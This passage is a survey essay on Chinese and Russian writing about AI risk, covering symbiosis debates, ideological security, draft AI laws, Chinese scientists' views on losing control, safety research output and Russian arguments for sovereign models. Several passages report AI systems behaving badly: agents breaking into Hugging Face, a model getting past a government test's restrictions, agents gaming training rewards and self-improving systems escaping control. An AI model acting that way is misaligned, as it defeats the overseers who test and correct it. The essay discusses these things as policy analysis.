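Zhu found two opposing schools among the scholars who wrote about human agency. One holds that people should judge AI by what it does for human beings and keep it as their tool. The other rejects this human-centred view and wants people to prepare for life alongside machines that may have interests of their own.

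Zeng Yi, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the best-known member of the second school. Zeng was lead author of the 2019 *Beijing AI Principles*, which call for "optimizing symbiosis" between people and AI, and later took the idea of harmony to UNESCO, where other delegates had it reworded. In an interview that Zhu quotes, Zeng called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted" because they neglect humanity's relationship with nature and will no longer fit if AI systems become conscious or turn into moral agents.

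Zeng and colleagues predict in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023) that humans will probably lose their place at the top of the "intelligence pyramid". In the slides for a talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng argues that aligning AI with human values isn't enough, because those values must also be able to change. Zeng expects changing human values to be harder than aligning AI, because human minds evolve slowly.

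According to Zhu, the scholar Song Bing argues that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism all have moral roots that don't put humans at the centre, which would explain why people in China fear AI less than people in the West do. It isn't clear that they do. Zhu cites two studies of Chinese online discussion, one of which found many people worried about humanity's long-term future, while the other found mostly talk of economic benefits.

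Other Chinese philosophers use the same traditions to reach the opposite conclusion. Hou Naizhen, at Hokkaido University in Japan, describes their debate in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (2022), a review of Chinese work on AI ethics from July 2017 to January 2021. Peng Guoxiang starts from the old idea that all things form one body (万物一体). Peng argues that people who insist AI must remain a tool are bound to see a conscious AI as a threat, and so rule out in advance that it could become a friend. Wu Genyou and Dong Ping start from the Confucian distinction between humans and beasts, and draw a similar line between humans and machines. Wu thinks this line helps prevent technology from alienating people or making society more unjust, while Dong wants it to protect human dignity. Fu Changzhen adds that a robot can react to feelings but has no natural feelings of its own, and so lacks the empathy on which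 human responsibility depends.

Confucian texts therefore don't settle the matter, and they are also hard to turn into rules for machines. JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at an American university, proposed that a robot should above all fulfil its assigned role, then avoid imposing on people what they least want, and then help them improve morally. Fang Xudong objected that such a robot might be indifferent to anything outside its role. The Confucian classic *Mencius* teaches that anyone who sees a small child about to fall into a well will feel alarm and pity, whatever their job.

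Peng's argument shows at most that a conscious AI could be friendly, and gives no reason to expect that it would be. Zeng seems well aware of the danger. In a lecture summarised in Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, Zeng compared humans facing a super AI to ants facing humans, and asked whether people who fear such an AI had ever thought of protecting ants. People can therefore want to live in harmony with future machines and still fear them.

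Some of the philosophers in Hou's review write about extinction directly. In 2018 Zhao Tingyang called an AI that could invent its own language and reflect on its whole system a fatal danger to humanity, and proposed building in a self-destruct program. Wang Tian'en, drawing on Nick Bostrom, argued in 2020 that nobody knows which human values to give an AI or how to give them, and hoped that a future super AI would help. This looks circular, because people would first need a super AI they could trust. Chen Xiaoping, who heads the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, thought in 2019 that machines would not rule people in the short term and that the long-term risk should be addressed through scientific research more than speculation.

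Both schools are still active. Li and Shou found that Chinese research on AI's ethical risks had moved towards symbiosis between humans and machines. A 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai recommends no longer treating humans and machines as opposites and suggests that they make ethical contracts, with humans still settling any conflict. To describe the risk from superintelligence, the report's Chinese text uses *shengcunlun* (生存论), a philosophical term for the study of human existence, instead of the usual phrase for existential risk. The English version calls superintelligence a "spherical risk of an existential nature", which sounds like extinction.

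### Generative AI and ideological security

A much larger Chinese literature deals with ideological security (意识形态安全), the protection of the Communist Party's official values against rival ideas and the scholarly counterpart of information sovereignty. *新时代十年我国意识形态安全的研究动向*, a survey of work since 2012, analysed 2,148 CSSCI articles, about eight times as many as Zhu's. Most of the 2,148 probably have little to do with AI, but they gave Chinese scholars a ready vocabulary for discussing ChatGPT.

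The link between ideas and the survival of the state comes from China's top leadership. *国内网络意识形态研究的学术图景* (2024), a review of research on online ideology by Hong Xiaonan and Zhai Siyu, opens with Xi Jinping's statement that to control online ideology is to guard the country's sovereignty and political power. On that view, a chatbot that gives the wrong answer about socialism is a security problem.

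ChatGPT made the problem urgent because an American company had trained it. In *被重塑的世界?* (roughly, "A world reshaped?"), Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong argue that whoever sets a model's algorithms influences its inputs and outputs, and so holds "discursive power" over its users. They consider this kind of ideological influence subtler than earlier kinds. Zeng Jinghan writes in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) that ChatGPT's success made people in China anxious about both losing a technological race and the security of the regime.

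*ChatGPT的涉华话语构建* (2026), by Chen and Sun, examines how ChatGPT talks about China. They asked it about terms connected with "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and analysed the wording of its answers. They found recurring themes of authoritarianism, human rights abuses and threat, often expressed indirectly, with no one taking responsibility for the claims. ChatGPT also tended to set out both sides and then sum up, which they thought made its answers more persuasive and hid its stance. They concluded that ChatGPT is an agent of Western ideology. That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a neutral answer, since a critic of the Chinese government could read the same answers as accurate. Asking a Chinese model the same questions would at least show which habits are common to chatbots in general.

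Jiang Guangxue and Zheng Fangyuan, who work in Peking University's administration and Party organisation, are concerned about Chinese models too. *基于AI"情绪价值"功能风险审视的高校网络思政治理* (2026) discusses students who confide in systems such as DeepSeek and treat them as mentors. Jiang and Zheng mention the gap in human contact, but their main concern is political education, which now competes with a machine trained on unverified material from the internet. They want universities to build and control their own specialised models.

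Some of this literature treats present harms as threats to the state. In *生成式人工智能的意识形态治理* (2024), Kong Dechen and Hou Yong discuss biased algorithms, leaks of private data and the digital divide, all of which are on Zhu's list. But they warn that bias makes ideology harder to supervise, that leaks endanger ideological security, and that the digital divide limits people's ability to express themselves on ideological matters. Scholars of international relations call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to the state's survival and so justifying exceptional measures. Kong and Hou also think generative AI could help the authorities spread their message more precisely.

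Two papers from 2025 propose different remedies from those in Zhu's articles. *人工智能时代主流意识形态传播中的风险及其化解路径*, by Wang Zengjie and Yuan Jianwei of a provincial Party school, proposes an "intelligent defense line" that begins with stronger Party leadership. *人工智能诱发国家政治安全风险的运作机理、样态表征及规制路径*, by Lan Zengni and Kang Sheng, calls for China to lead in AI technology and hold to Marxist principles.

In *人工智能会生成意识形态吗?* ("Does AI generate ideology?", 2025), Liu Weibing argues that AI has no consciousness and that its output is the product of many people's combined labour. In Liu's view, the output becomes ideology when capital and existing political struggles shape how people use it. Others in the field treat ideology as something foreigners put into a machine, but this Marxist argument would apply to a Chinese company's model as well as an American one.

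Many of these authors work in schools of Marxism, Party schools or university Party offices, where ideology is part of the job. Their articles show that ideological security is a well-established subject, but not how far economists or contract law professors share the concern.

### Social stability and conflict between states

Other scholars worry more about rumours than about doctrine. Shi Huiling and Zhang Zhuoya, in *生成式人工智能在政策传播中的应用与风险规避* (2025), expect generative AI to help officials explain policies to the public, but warn that officials will lose their role as gatekeepers and that false reports about policy will spread out of control. The trade magazine 数字经济 ("Digital Economy", 2026) describes how such rumours can enter a feedback loop, in which someone publishes convincing fake material, developers collect it as training data, and the next model repeats it.

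English-speaking and European researchers also study false information, usually as a danger to the people it deceives or to democracy. These Chinese authors are more concerned with public order and the state's ability to guide opinion.

International relations scholars extend the argument to war. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025), study "cognitive warfare", the use of information to change how an opponent thinks. Generative AI makes the material for it cheap to produce and quick to evolve, and leaves lasting "information pollution". Jia and Wang expect this to deepen divisions between countries and raise the risk of military conflict.

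Qi Haotian, of Peking University, divides AI risks into a higher and a lower group in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism", 2025). The higher group includes military systems, power grids, medical care and sensitive personal data, and Qi warns that leaks of such data could cause political, economic and social shocks. Qi puts biased hiring software in the lower group because greater transparency can limit the damage, whereas the EU's AI Act classes it as high-risk. They differ partly because Qi wants to explain when countries compete or cooperate over AI, and biased hiring rarely affects that.

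This literature now also covers the misuse of frontier AI. In a 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao Qian examines how terrorists and other non-state groups could use the most capable models for cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous systems, and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Xiao relies partly on the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, so some Chinese security scholars now work from the same evidence as Western safety researchers.

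### The proposed AI law

Chinese legal scholars have called for binding law, and in 2024 a group led by Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun drafted an *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The draft sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, allows companies to train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and protects the intellectual property in works that people make with AI's help.

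A rival proposal, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and put special duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run. The April 2024 version requires a licence for activities on a "negative list" and only registration for everything else, to spare the industry excessive paperwork, according to Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law*. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the draft by Zhang and Yang's group as risk-based, with tighter control of advanced systems. Chinese scholars' preference for binding law is not necessarily a preference for strict law, since both proposals try to help the industry as well as restrain it.

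The government has moved more slowly than the professors. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025, as Zhang Linghan pointed out in a commentary translated by Geopolitechs. In its May 2026 plan, the State Council again promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). According to Legal 500, there was still no official draft in August.

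Narrower rules have come sooner. Measures on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The measures cover the kind of chatbot that worries Jiang Guangxue and Zheng.

### Whether the order of concerns has changed

Nobody seems to have repeated Zhu's hand count for the years since ChatGPT. Privacy is still near the top in Jiang's later collection, which runs to 2024, so there is no good evidence that the order has changed within AI ethics. The many recent articles on ideological security don't prove a change either, because the subject was already large before generative AI. Many of its authors never use the word "ethics", so Zhu's search would have missed them in 2020 too.

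The share of writing about AI that comes from outside ethics has probably changed, and so have the meanings of some of the old terms. Kong and Hou treat a leak of private data as a threat to ideological security, whereas an ethicist would usually start with the person whose data leaked. A new count should therefore search for "AI ethics" and for AI together with "ideological security", report the two sets separately, and record for each mention of privacy whether the author is concerned about harm to the citizen or to the state.

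## What Chinese computer scientists say about losing control of AI

Zhu's review contained almost nothing by scientists or engineers, but Chinese computer scientists do discuss AI risk, mostly in technical papers, speeches and interviews. Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, three of the most vocal, all think people could lose control of advanced AI, but they disagree about how soon to worry and about whether a machine can be both very intelligent and fully under control.

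*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces Chinese scientists' statements on the subject back to 2015. Its author chose the scientists partly because they were outspoken, so they may not be typical of Chinese engineers. But their statements are evidence against the view of Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst who told Congress in 2025 that he suspected China had "no parallel conversation" about the risks.

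### Huang Tiejun: from a pause to stronger defences

Huang is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory that built some of China's first large language models. In a 2015 article he argued that nothing fundamental stopped engineers from building a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. Electronic parts can be smaller and faster than neurons, and machines can run without rest, work together in any number and improve themselves repeatedly. Huang hoped such a mind would be less narrow than ours and would carry humanity past its physical limits, though he admitted people might meet devils instead of angels.

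In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI, apparently the one Wen Gao co-wrote. They named three sources of danger: nobody can see how a model reaches its answers, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a system may develop a "consciousness" that people can't control. They proposed studying how models work, aligning and controlling them, and setting standards for their design, training and data. Western safety researchers had already divided their field in much the same way.

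Huang signed the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. That is implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models since then. In the same interview he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness.

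These positions are compatible if a pause gives people time to build the shields, but Huang didn't make that argument. His metaphor also fits some risks better than others. A shield against hackers who use AI could be software that finds and repairs weaknesses before the hackers can exploit them, but it is much less clear what would shield people from a system that has escaped their control and keeps improving itself.

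Huang has called for as much investment in responding to AI risks as in developing AI, though he doubts this will happen. BAAI itself has produced little safety research. Huang also distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser, and puts the flood of low-quality AI text in the second group. This second group is close to Grunwald's idea of gradual disruption.

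### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. He began to speak publicly about safety more recently than Huang. His best-known idea is the "AI-45° law", which is that capability and safety should advance equally, forming a 45-degree line on a chart of one against the other. Shortly before Zhou's speech, METR had published a similar chart, with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other, which may have influenced him.

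The law amounts to ΔS = ΔC, where ΔS is the change in safety and ΔC is the change in capability. Safety and capability have no common unit, so a laboratory could make its line steeper just by changing the scale. Equal progress also preserves any existing gap. If capability stands at 60 and safety at 30, and both gain 20 points, safety is still 30 points behind. If safety lags, as Zhou often complains, it should advance faster than capability for a while. The law is more useful as an argument about budgets than as a test of whether a particular model is safe. The laboratory's risk framework, which sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits, comes closer to such a test.

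The paper that sets out the law also contains a roadmap, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". It borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who describes three levels of causal reasoning, from lowest to highest: noticing that things occur together, predicting what an action will do, and imagining what would have happened if things had been different.

| Layer | Pearl's counterpart | What it adds | Example |
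|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Association | Roughly the right behaviour | Training on examples of good answers |
| Intervenable | Intervention | Ways for people to correct the system | Learning from human or AI feedback |
| Reflectable | Counterfactuals | A system that examines its own actions and values | Predicting an action's consequences before taking it |

A company building a customer service model, for instance, would first train it on good replies, then correct it when it closed complaints without solving them. At the top layer, the model itself would check whether closing a complaint was what the customer wanted. Zhou and his co-authors expected safety to depend more on the upper two layers as systems moved from perceiving and reasoning to making decisions, acting on their own and working together. They thought OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already partly reached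 the top layer.

The roadmap sorts some methods oddly. It puts "unlearning", which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in the bottom layer and learning from feedback in the middle one, although both often just train the model further. It also lists methods that are still research goals, such as ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them. The top layer depends on the system whose values are in doubt, and a model with bad values might use them to judge its own conduct.

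Zhou wants developers to build safety into AI from the start instead of adding it later. His laboratory trained its main example, SafeWork-R1, on samples of step-by-step reasoning and then with rewards for answers that a computer could check. Other companies train their reasoning models in much the same way, so it is hard to see what makes this one safe by design.

Still, Zhou has backed his words with resources, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He also chairs a standards working group whose vice-chairs include an official from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

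### Zhang Bo: control is already failing

Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978, divides the history of AI into generations. Early expert systems followed rules that people had written, which made them rigid. Today's systems learn from data, which makes them more capable but also fragile and hard to explain or control. Zhang wants a third generation that combines knowledge with data.

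At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once robots were about as intelligent as humans. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant that engineers cannot reliably direct or predict a neural network. His examples of harm were biased algorithms and fake videos.

That is weaker than the usual claim about loss of control, because people can still switch off a biased program. But if engineers can't make crude systems behave as intended, they have little reason to be confident about powerful ones. A counterargument is that better models often follow instructions more reliably because they understand them better. A powerful system may also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a crude one may simply be unable to do the task. The failures Zhang describes are therefore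 a reason for caution, but they don't show how a much more capable system would fail.

Zhang also thinks intelligence and control are in tension, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. This is his main disagreement with Zhou, whose law assumes that safety can keep pace with capability at every level. If Zhang is right, safety can't keep pace, at least where it means obedience.

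Zhang's remedies depend on the cause. For deliberate misuse (*lanyong*, 滥用), he wants legal limits and pressure from public opinion. For accidents (*wuyong*, 误用), he wants thorough testing, supervision from research to use, and plans for repairing the damage. By 2023 he was proposing that developers of autonomous systems build evaluations and predictions into the design process, which resembles what the EU's Code of Practice and a Californian law now require. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress these problems. He is blunter about machines more intelligent than people, saying that "we will lose control over them" and that they need restrictions.

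### What they mean by consciousness

Huang's 2021 paper gives "consciousness" two incompatible roles. In one passage, the researchers want AGI to develop something like human consciousness because they hope this will make it easier to interpret. Elsewhere, the paper treats consciousness as the trait that allows a machine to evade control. The first passage also relies on "meta-learning", in which a system learns how to learn. One general method of learning might be easier to study than many specialised ones, but it might also be more abstract and so harder to understand.

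The paper's advice on giving machines human values is no clearer. It calls evolutionary algorithms, which try many variants and keep the best, a "feasible route", but a paragraph later it calls this extremely difficult and says that only a complete simulation of a human brain would work.

Zhang Bo uses similar language when he warns of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). He probably means that a system would have lasting goals, understand its situation and make plans, none of which requires consciousness. Bareis and colleagues found the same confusion in their sample of existential risk papers, so it isn't unique to China.

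*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that these ideas have not faced the kind of argument common on forums such as LessWrong. That may be true of the 2021 paper, but many of the other statements come from speeches and interviews, which are rarely precise in any country. Technical papers are a better guide to the quality of Chinese research. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions extensive Chinese surveys of alignment methods, as well as SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

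### How much safety research China produces

The most useful counts come from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted technical papers on frontier AI safety, including work on the misuse of AI in biology and on whether language models seek power. The newest edition came out in July 2026, and its figures below come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

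| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before May 2024 | nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | around 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

Output has nearly quadrupled in about two years. The more recent rise, from 36 to 57 papers, is less certain because it compares two single months. If papers appeared at random, the difference would have a standard error of about 10, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but a conference deadline might. EconoTimes doesn't explain how Concordia selected the papers, so a wider search could also account for part of the growth since 2024.

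These papers are a small part of what others call AI safety. ETO's much broader definition gives an average of about 94 papers a month for 2019–2024. Neither count compares safety with capability, which Zhou's law would require.

China's safety research depends heavily on institutions that answer to the state. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. Nick Corvino, whose essay EconoTimes discusses, wrote that independent researchers have "basically no money". American and British safety researchers can apply to donors such as Coefficient Giving, but a foreign non-profit that wants to fund work in China must register an office there or go through a Chinese partner.

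Concordia AI also tests frontier models itself. In May 2026 it reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its testing platform in July, so some of the increase may come from a change in method.

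### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several Chinese groups then competed to become their country's counterpart. A coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association won, and it debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris.

The association's leading figures, who were already well known, include Andrew Yao, Lan Xue and Zeng Yi. Yao has signed joint statements with Western scientists since 2023. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association and described it as China's equivalent of the other institutes. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua University, where Yao, Xue and Fu all work. Its members include BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these two,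 the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little experience with AI and may be there to represent industry's interests.

The association can speak for China abroad and advise the government. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association also did not appear able to test models independently, although some of its members do. Their tests range from whether a model damages China's image to whether it will help someone make dangerous chemicals. Fu said the association had government support, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear.

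There are good reasons to call it a display. The website was only in English. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses them. The English version of a launch document calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for warnings but doesn't mention thresholds, which would be a more demanding commitment.

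The people behind the association nevertheless seem sincere. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was like a new species and that, if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated." Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts really are worried about catastrophe, while the government probably supports the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. This reading seems the most plausible. An association that serves the government's diplomacy still gives the experts a way to raise their concerns with officials.

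Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of the association's domestic influence. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety and the organisers published an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but it remained unclear how anyone would carry them out. In October, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) still identified obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence. A budget, permanent staff and the power to test models before release would be much stronger evidence of commitment than another plenary session.

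### Reactions to the incidents of 2026, and the sceptics

Chinese researchers were studying AI agents before the break-ins of summer 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, another issue of Concordia's newsletter, covers technical papers on agent security and a standards body's 90-page report on 11 threats from agents.

The incidents also involved Chinese models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British government test, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful. People in China can therefore cite the same attack as a warning about losing control and as an argument for open models that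 anyone can download and modify.

Direct reactions from Chinese computer scientists are scarce, and Huang, Zhou and Zhang don't seem to have published any analysis of the break-ins. Zhou and Lan Xue did join Yoshua Bengio that summer at Concordia's forum in Shanghai, where topics included open models and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems).

Fang Shimin is a science writer, not a computer scientist, who publishes in Chinese on the American platform Substack. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great is the danger of AI, really?", October 2026), he dismisses fears of extinction by superintelligence as the result of too much science fiction, arguing that current AI has no real intelligence. But he thinks a disaster from loss of control is possible and increasingly likely, because companies want models that can improve their own code without people checking each step. He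 compares this to biological evolution, which nobody directs, and cites the attack on Hugging Face as a case where control has already failed.

Fang's position is more coherent than it may look, since a system could do enormous damage without being intelligent in his sense or killing everyone. His confidence that AI won't cause extinction is the weak point, because if models can keep improving themselves without supervision, their present limits are poor evidence of what they will eventually be able to do.

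A major state-affiliated think tank gave a different reason for calm. In a report, it accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The ranking predates the summer's incidents. It also seems to rest mainly on likelihood, which leaves it open to Huw Price's objection.

Engineers at AI companies have other worries. In September, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote a widely read blog post about a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has to use weaker versions. According to Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he expected AI to match his own specialised programming within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the models anyway. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI, and he wanted it to be open and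 cheap. So he accepts that AI may surpass people, but he worries more about who will own it than about whether anyone can control it.

Some company leaders discuss self-improving AI mostly as a goal. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may expect AI that can replace their engineers but not AI that could overpower them.

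### How to read statements made under political limits

Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party in public, and officials sometimes ask a prominent person to repeat a message. Experts have more freedom while the leadership hasn't made up its mind, so the date of a statement matters. Huang wrote about superhuman machines in 2015 and published his paper in 2021. He could not have been repeating the position of China's internet regulator in either text, because the regulator first described a loss-of-control scenario in a safety framework in September 2024.

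Similar statements from Chinese scientists are weaker evidence of personal belief today because they are now politically safe to make. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

In September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI down as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Chinese scientists who don't call for a slowdown may therefore oppose the idea, or they may simply be wary of contradicting the government. Huang moved from advocating a pause to advocating stronger shields before the ministry's statement, but the leadership was already promoting AI as a source of economic growth, so it is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind.

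Liu's blog post shows how politics can distort even a frank statement. He started to describe a good future, which he called communism, and stopped because he worried that the passage wouldn't get past the censors, but he criticized Anthropic at full length. Foreign readers who take the post as a complete account of his views would probably overestimate how much of his concern is about American companies.

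A statement's audience and language also help in interpreting it. A joint statement in English may reflect a wish to join an international group of far-sighted scientists, especially if the signatory has written little else on the subject. A speech in Chinese to a Chinese audience is less likely to be aimed at foreigners. Where a document exists in both languages, as the association's launch document does, it is best to compare the two versions.

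Some claims also serve the speaker's interests. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that several people at the Shanghai conference argued that American limits on computing power weaken safety by leaving Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing. This may well be true, but laboratories that want more chips would have reason to make the argument even if it were false.

Spending and published tests are harder to fake than expressions of concern, and by that standard Zhou's laboratory has done more than Huang's. Chinese companies have a poor record. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments. But the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety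 test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch.

The 3.6% probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because a list that long must include many minor versions and weak early models. Companies may also test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does. Still, outsiders can't check private results. Asia Society's report also found that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. Some signs of change appeared in October 2026, when Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their training rewards.

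## What Russian researchers write about: sovereignty, values and a small literature on extinction

Several Russian political scientists fear that Russia and its neighbours will come to depend on American models, which the United States could withdraw and which may spread Western values among their users. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek had a similar worry about companies, that a few would keep the best AI for themselves. A smaller group of Russian philosophers writes about existential risk, though some of them use "existential" for threats to Russia as well as to humanity.

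### Why a country might want its own models

Pantserev (2026), in *AI-technologies as a Basis for Ensuring Technological Sovereignty*, puts OpenAI's cost of training GPT-4o at $100 million and the cost of adapting an already released model at $300–600. Small companies and poorer countries therefore download a finished model, usually an American one, and train it a little further on their own data. In a ranking Pantserev compiled, the United States had 69 notable models in 2025, China had 35 and South Korea, in third place, had eight.

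American models are trained mostly on Western text. Pantserev argues that they absorb Western values along with the language and pass them on to users in countries with a different "cultural and civilizational code", where these values often begin to replace national ones.

People then come to rely on the models. Pantserev, of Saint Petersburg State University, calls AI an indispensable assistant in work such as translation, medical diagnosis and programming, and mentions in passing that government bodies are starting to use it too. This reliance lets the United States influence public opinion abroad and decide which countries get its technology and on what terms. Pantserev concludes that Russia and its partners need their own models, training data and data centres.

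The argument about supply is convincing because Russia has already lost access to some foreign technology. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many leading Western technology companies left Russia. From 13 April that year, GitHub, the main website for sharing code, blocked the accounts of Russian companies and developers, including the banks Sber and Alfa-Bank. Pantserev expects any country that has to store its data in the United States to face the same pressure.

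Pantserev's evidence about values is much weaker. He doesn't ask a model any questions and relies on other researchers, several of whom study Africa, such as Abeba Birhane, who has written about the continent's "algorithmic colonization". Their complaint about American companies is also common among English-speaking ethics researchers. But a model can handle a local language badly without changing its users' values, so the claim about values needs separate evidence.

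Some of the figures are also less informative than they look. Pantserev counts 4,280 data centres in the United States and 183 in Russia, but only 369 in China, fewer than in Britain or Germany, even though China has the two largest in the world by floor area. He also estimates that Russian developers are about a year behind. He bases this on the release of two leading Russian language models in 2023 and Western ones in 2022, but those dates are weak evidence of the gap in quality now.

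### Kazakh and Kyrgyz models with an American base

Pantserev's main examples come from Central Asia. In 2024 Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan released ISSAI KAZ-LLM, a Kazakh-language model. Its developers started with Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, and trained it further on 150 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in Kazakh, Russian and Turkish. Kyrgyzstan's AkylAI, a chatbot from the same year, also uses Llama.

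Pantserev considers such models national in language but still American underneath. That might be true, and it would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could ask Llama, the Kazakh model and a Russian model the same questions about family, religion and politics, and compare the answers with surveys of people in Kazakhstan. If the Kazakh model's answers were still like Llama's despite the extra training, Pantserev would have a good case.

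The worry about supply hardly applies to these two models. Meta can stop releasing new versions, but it can't take back a model that a university in Astana has already downloaded. A country that uses ChatGPT over the internet is in a much weaker position, because OpenAI can close that country's accounts in a day. The two halves of the sovereignty argument therefore apply to different products, and downloading a foreign model solves most of the supply problem.

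A more modest argument for local models, which doesn't depend on believing in a clash of civilisations, is that they know more about local life. *"Digital Humanism" as a Way to Overcome the Existential Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Belobragina, 2025) gives the example of Kandinsky, an image generator from Sber. When a user asks for a "cherry nine", it draws a cherry-coloured car, because Russians call one model of Lada a "nine". A foreign system might draw the number 9 made of cherries.

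Pantserev doesn't expect each country to manage alone. He proposes that the Eurasian Economic Union, which includes Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, set up an alliance of AI developers and build a family of models for all its members' state languages. The members would also share data centres and training data and harmonise their laws. He also wants Russia to offer its partners better terms than Turkey does. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to the Organization of Turkic States, which is discussing a Turkic language model.

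A reader in Kazakhstan could make the same argument against Pantserev's shared system. Kazakhstan has 15 data centres and Kyrgyzstan has three, so Russia would almost certainly dominate the system, and a model trained largely on Russian text would presumably carry Russian values. Pantserev asks for training data that reflects each member's culture, which would help, but he doesn't explain why dependence on Moscow would threaten Kazakh sovereignty less than dependence on California.

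### When the national model won't discuss politics

A country's own models can also fail its citizens. Fedorov (2025), in *New applications of artificial intelligence in elections*, examines how language models could help election observers and voters. An assistant could handle routine work with electoral law and statistics, leaving observers more time to interview candidates and voters. Models could also explain politics to citizens and encourage them to take part through the usual channels.

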